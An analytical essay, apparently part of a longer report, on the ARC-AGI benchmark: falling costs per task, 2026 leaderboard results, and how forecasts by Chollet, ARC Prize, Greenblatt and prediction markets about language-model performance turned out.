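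At the current price for o3-preview, the cost per task fell about 54-fold in the eleven months between the 6-sample o3-preview and Gemini 3 Pro. The *Addendum* instead uses $200 a task for o3-preview, a figure based on o1-pro, which makes the fall look 400-fold. Comparisons written between March and December 2025 often need the same correction.

Prices kept dropping. According to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, the Chinese model of that name scored 89.0% on the semi-private set in July 2026 at two cents a task. That is slightly higher than o3-preview's score with 1,024 samples, at around one two-hundred-thousandth of the cost. Even at its lowest setting, the DeepSeek model scored 84%. DeepSeek also published the weights, so outsiders can run the model, which they could never do with o3-preview.

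The best verified score on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2026 is 98.5%. ARC Prize's *Results*, with entries up to 20 November, lists ten systems with that score, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5 had already reached it in June. The list doesn't include costs, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which for 100 tasks means less than $100 each. The identical scores are odd for ten systems from three companies. The systems may all be failing the same one or two tasks, perhaps because those tasks are ambiguous or their recorded answers are wrong, but outsiders can't check this because the tasks are unpublished.

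o3-preview failed about 34 tasks on the public evaluation set, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists only four that Claude Opus 5 failed on both settings tested. By then, though, the public tasks had been online for seven years, and ARC Prize had sent the semi-private ones to many companies' servers. *ARC Prize 2025* warns that a reasoning model's abilities still depend on knowledge from its training, which creates new forms of contamination even when the test tasks are hidden. The 2026 scores show that current models can solve these puzzles cheaply, but they can't show how much o3-preview's 300 practice tasks helped it.

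## Which predictions did the leaderboard test, and how did they turn out?

On 11 June 2024, the day ARC Prize launched, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet why the biggest language model of the coming year would not master ARC (*Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*). Chollet answered that a language model stores a huge number of small programs picked up from its training text and, given a prompt, retrieves one that fits and applies it. He said people do this too, but can also build a new program out of familiar pieces when nothing in memory fits. He called this second ability program synthesis and thought language models were very bad at it.

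His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. He said models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but failed at nine. A model that had learned the general procedure would handle every shift equally well.

ARC tasks are a good test of this theory because their rules are simple but new. Their solutions are short in Python, so a model that could build even simple programs should do well. Chollet concluded from the low scores that models could not do this, and that making them bigger would only add stored programs. He rejected the rival explanation that models struggle to read grids as text, because a model trained on some of the tasks could solve small variations of them. The o3-preview result later supported him on that point, since the model took only text and still scored 75.7%.

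### The 80% forecast

Chollet told Patel that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year. He allowed that it might happen, but said people would then have to look at how the model did it, because training on millions or billions of similar puzzles would still be memorisation. Whether his prediction was right depends on the task set, the cost limit and whether the model had to be on sale, and he didn't specify any of these.

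| What counts | Best known score by the deadline | Did a model reach 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| Any model at any cost, semi-private set | 87.5% (o3-preview) | Yes |
| Any model within $10,000, semi-private set | 75.7% (o3-preview) | No |
| Any model within $10,000, public evaluation set | 82.8% (o3-preview) | Yes, at the December 2024 price |
| Released models, semi-private set | 53% (o3, April 2025) | No |

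The public set is a reasonable choice because ARC Prize had not yet introduced the semi-private set when Chollet spoke. But Knoop warned in the same interview that any score on the public tasks needs a caveat. The 75.7% score is only about one standard error below 80%, so the "No" is a close result.

It is very unlikely that any model on sale by 11 June 2025 scored close to 80%. In April, ARC Prize measured o3 at 53% and called it the strongest public model it had tested. Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out that summer, still scored under 70%.

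The proviso about similar puzzles does not help Chollet much, because OpenAI disclosed training on about 300 ARC tasks, far fewer than millions, and he had agreed in the interview that some ARC-like training was fair. The forecast was right about products but wrong about what a laboratory could do.

Another of Chollet's forecasts in the interview turned out worse. Patel said some of his friends expected developers to add deliberate reasoning to language models within a couple of years, by rewarding chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. They thought this would be fairly straightforward, but Chollet called it "the very hard and unobvious part". OpenAI released o1-preview three months after the interview, and ARC Prize described its training as reinforcement learning on written reasoning. o3-preview followed three months after that. Outsiders can't tell how hard the work was, but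 it took no longer than Patel's friends had expected.

### Learning, or program search?

Greenblatt's result with GPT-4o started a dispute over whether language models can learn anything from a prompt. Greenblatt argued that nobody could now believe all three of these claims:

1. Scoring around 50% on ARC-AGI takes at least a little learning on each task.
2. Picking from a few thousand candidate programs does not count as learning.
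3. Language models never learn while they are answering.

He accepted the first two and rejected the third. In support of the second, he pointed out that a few thousand random Python programs would be useless. GPT-4o must have got close to the right program after reading the examples, or there would have been no correct program to select.

A rough calculation supports him. Choosing one program out of 8,160 provides at most log₂(8,160) ≈ 13 bits of information. Specifying even a short program takes far more, perhaps a few hundred bits, so the rest had to come from GPT-4o and its prompt. Greenblatt's handwritten examples provided some of that information, but he reused them across tasks, so they can't have contained each task's rule.

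The first claim is weaker. Chollet and colleagues report that brute-force programs had together solved 49% of the private set. Those programs did not learn. Greenblatt raised this worry and thought it applied much less to his method. That seems right, because brute-force searches usually combine operations that people chose for ARC, while GPT-4o wrote ordinary Python.

Chollet's reply, which a commenter quoted under Greenblatt's post, in effect rejects the second claim. Generating many programs, running them and keeping the ones that work is program search, and he had recommended using a language model to guide such a search. On this view the whole system adapts to the task, even if the model inside it only retrieves what it has memorized. Chollet had recognized this category before Greenblatt posted the result. In the June interview, Patel mentioned that Greenblatt and a colleague had reached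 25% with Claude Opus and a code interpreter, and Chollet called adding an interpreter "legitimate".

Greenblatt objected that if any use of Python counts as such a hybrid, the claim that hybrids are necessary means little. Human programmers also do much better with an interpreter, and nobody concludes that they lack intelligence. Another commenter answered that the claim still ruled out a language model scoring highly by just reading the task and writing down the answer.

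Chollet and Greenblatt disagreed less about GPT-4o itself than they seemed to. Chollet had said that models have a "very poor ability" to build new programs or adapt old ones, which is weaker than saying they have none. GPT-4o did adapt old programs when it fixed its own near misses, but it needed about 3,000 tries per task to fix a fifth of the failures. Greenblatt also called its learning very weak. They disagreed mainly about whether better models would be much better at learning.

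### Chollet's reading of o3

o3-preview did roughly what the commenter had described. It read each task as text and wrote down the answer, with no interpreter to test its ideas. In ARC Prize's report on the o3 test, Chollet nevertheless interpreted the result as a success for program search. He suggested that o3 searches through possible chains of written reasoning, probably with a second model judging them, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through possible moves in a board game. Each chain is then a program in plain English. He said openly that this was speculation.

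He also listed two differences between o3 and the system he had been recommending. The model that evaluates the chains may make mistakes on unfamiliar tasks, a problem that running a program on the examples would avoid. And o3 depended on reasoning data that people had written and labelled, whereas AlphaZero can learn a game on its own.

The expensive run of o3-preview used tens of millions of tokens per task because it made 1,024 separate samples. The model already did well with six samples, or about 335,000 tokens per task. Chollet thought that o3 needed so many tokens because it had to explore an enormous number of paths, but the token counts do not require that explanation. The model may well try out and drop ideas within a sample, but that is program search only in a loose sense that would also include a person thinking aloud.

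Whether o3 counts as a language model depends on how narrowly the term is defined. Chollet wrote that o3 fixes "the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", which seems to put it outside that paradigm. If a language model is defined as a frozen network that answers straight away, his 80% forecast still holds. But under that definition, the forecast could never have failed in the way his opponents expected, because they also thought that models would need added reasoning. Patel had asked about the biggest model in a year's time, and o3-preview is a fair answer to that question.

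If a model had scored high on new tasks by answering immediately, with no written reasoning, retraining or search, that would have been clear evidence against Chollet's theory. The best such model of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 14%, and Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick did worse in 2025. So his narrow claim about models that answer immediately held up well.

His broader claim, that real progress needed a different type of model, did badly. In June he expected progress to come from a symbolic search program guided by neural networks, but o3-preview apparently needed no symbolic program. By the time o3-preview appeared, he was also counting test-time training as a form of program synthesis. If written reasoning counts too, every high-scoring method of 2024 was program synthesis, and it is hard to say what result would contradict his broader theory.

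### ARC Prize's own forecasts

Knoop said in the June interview that he did not expect anyone to win the Grand Prize that year, and that ARC would probably take years. He was right. The best offline score of 2024 was 55.5%, and ARC Prize did not award the prize in 2024 or 2025.

ARC Prize was less successful at predicting how reasoning models would do. In its September 2024 notes on o1-preview, it predicted that systems like o1 "will still struggle" with problems that need brand new reasoning. Three months later, it wrote that everyone would have to change their intuitions about AI because of o3.

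Two weeks before that announcement, Chollet and colleagues had estimated that reaching 85% by Greenblatt's method would take about 100 million programs per task and a multi-million-dollar budget. Nobody has tried it, and the budget looks too low. If Greenblatt's leaderboard entry spent its full allowance of about $20 per task, its 2,048 programs cost about a cent each, so 100 million would cost $1 million per task. The estimate was a sensible argument against that method, but it was a poor guide to how soon a model would reach 85%. o3-preview passed 85% with 1,024 samples per task, for about $340,000 in total at the December 2024 price.

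When it opened the leaderboard, ARC Prize also predicted that after a conceptual breakthrough there, high scores would "rapidly roll down" to the offline contest. In 2024 the most important idea, test-time training, moved in the opposite direction. Jack Cole of MindsAI was using it offline before ARC-AGI-Pub existed, and the MIT and Cornell entry that ARC Prize verified in December brought it to the open leaderboard.

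o3-preview's success took much longer to reach the offline contest. ARC Prize switched the contest to the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and the winning score that year was 24%. The breakthrough came in the results of 4 December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks with open-source systems that run offline. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score and calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the top score would have won in this final year even below 85%, so the score is better evidence than the prize.

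The offline teams got there almost two years after o3-preview passed 85% on the easier ARC-AGI-1, which is too slow to count as "rapidly". On ARC-AGI-2 alone the delay was probably shorter, since Imbue's 95% with a commercial model also dates from 2026. It is unclear how much commercial models helped the offline teams. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, so at least some of the progress came without a large model.

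The forecast about ARC-AGI-2 was correct. In December 2024, ARC Prize suggested that o3 might score below 30% on the new tasks even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95%. The released o3 scored 1.9% on its low setting and 2.9% on medium. It was a weaker system than o3-preview, but it would have needed about ten times the score to reach 30%. The forecast was fairly safe, because ARC Prize already had early test data.

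Chollet wrote in the same report that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a newer attempt to make such tasks. It is a set of video-game-like environments without stated goals, which ARC Prize described as easy for people and hard for AI. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard test with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter that let it carry its reasoning from move to move.

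### Greenblatt's five forecasts

Greenblatt attached probabilities to his predictions in June 2024 and went back to three of them after o3-preview.

| Probability | Forecast | His later verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | With GPT-4o, $10 million of compute and a year, three top engineers could beat typical crowd-workers for under $100 a task | Looks right, since o3 did it for about $20 |
| 35% | The same team could reach 85% | o3 fell short at that price, but he should probably have gone higher |
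| 60% | His own method would beat typical crowd-workers if used with a next-generation model that had much better vision | None |
| 30% | The same combination would reach 85% | None |
| 80% | Next-generation models such as GPT-5 would substantially advance ARC-AGI scores | Clearly right, if o3 counts |

The first four predictions are about experiments that nobody ran. o3-preview is only indirect evidence for the first two, because OpenAI had made other advances that Greenblatt's hypothetical team would not have had. However, he thought OpenAI had probably spent much less than $10 million and a year on ARC-AGI specifically. The human baseline was also lower than he had assumed. He guessed that crowd-workers would score about 70%, but LeGris and colleagues later measured 64.2% with three attempts.

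His verdict on the 35% forecast may underrate o3. The forecast was about the public evaluation set, where o3-preview scored 82.8% at about $17 a task. Spending $100 a task would allow 2.6 more doublings of compute. The score on that set rose by about 1.2 points per doubling, which gives roughly 86%. That estimate is too close to 85% to tell whether o3-preview would have reached it.

The 60% and 30% forecasts became much less interesting once models could score well without the extra help. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 75% in November 2025, so adding thousands of programs and a way to test them would almost certainly have beaten the crowd-workers. The last forecast came true even if o3 is not counted. GPT-5, which he had named as an example, scored 65.7%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o.

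Greenblatt concluded that his predictions looked reasonable, if a bit underconfident about AI progress. He also lost some play money in a prediction market because he had not expected OpenAI to target ARC-AGI.

### What forecasting sites predicted

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, had the same argument over what counts as a language model's own work. The title of the market *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?* required more than 50%, but its terms required public demonstrations of GPT-4 or Claude Opus solving at least 50% of the questions. Greenblatt's own test had come out at exactly 50%. Some traders credited GPT-4o, others credited Greenblatt's script, and one suggested cancelling the market. Its creator pointed to the ARC-AGI-Pub leaderboard, where Greenblatt had 42%. By that standard the answer was no, because the entries that later passed 50% used other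 models.

Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* required a score of 85% on the private set, even if ARC Prize later changed its own requirements. The terms did not cover a change of tasks, which became a problem when ARC Prize moved the contest to ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. Traders put the chance at 49% at one point, but nobody won the prize that year. A narrower market, Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*, resolved No on 5 December 2025.

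The forecasters on Metaculus, another prediction site, were closer. For Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025), 124 people predicted the top score on the contest's public leaderboard on 31 August, with a median of 24%. The winning score in November was also 24%, but on the private tasks.

Traders in another Manifold market at one point gave a 45% chance that ARC Prize would award any part of the Grand Prize before 1 January 2027. Chen's award appears to settle that market as a yes.
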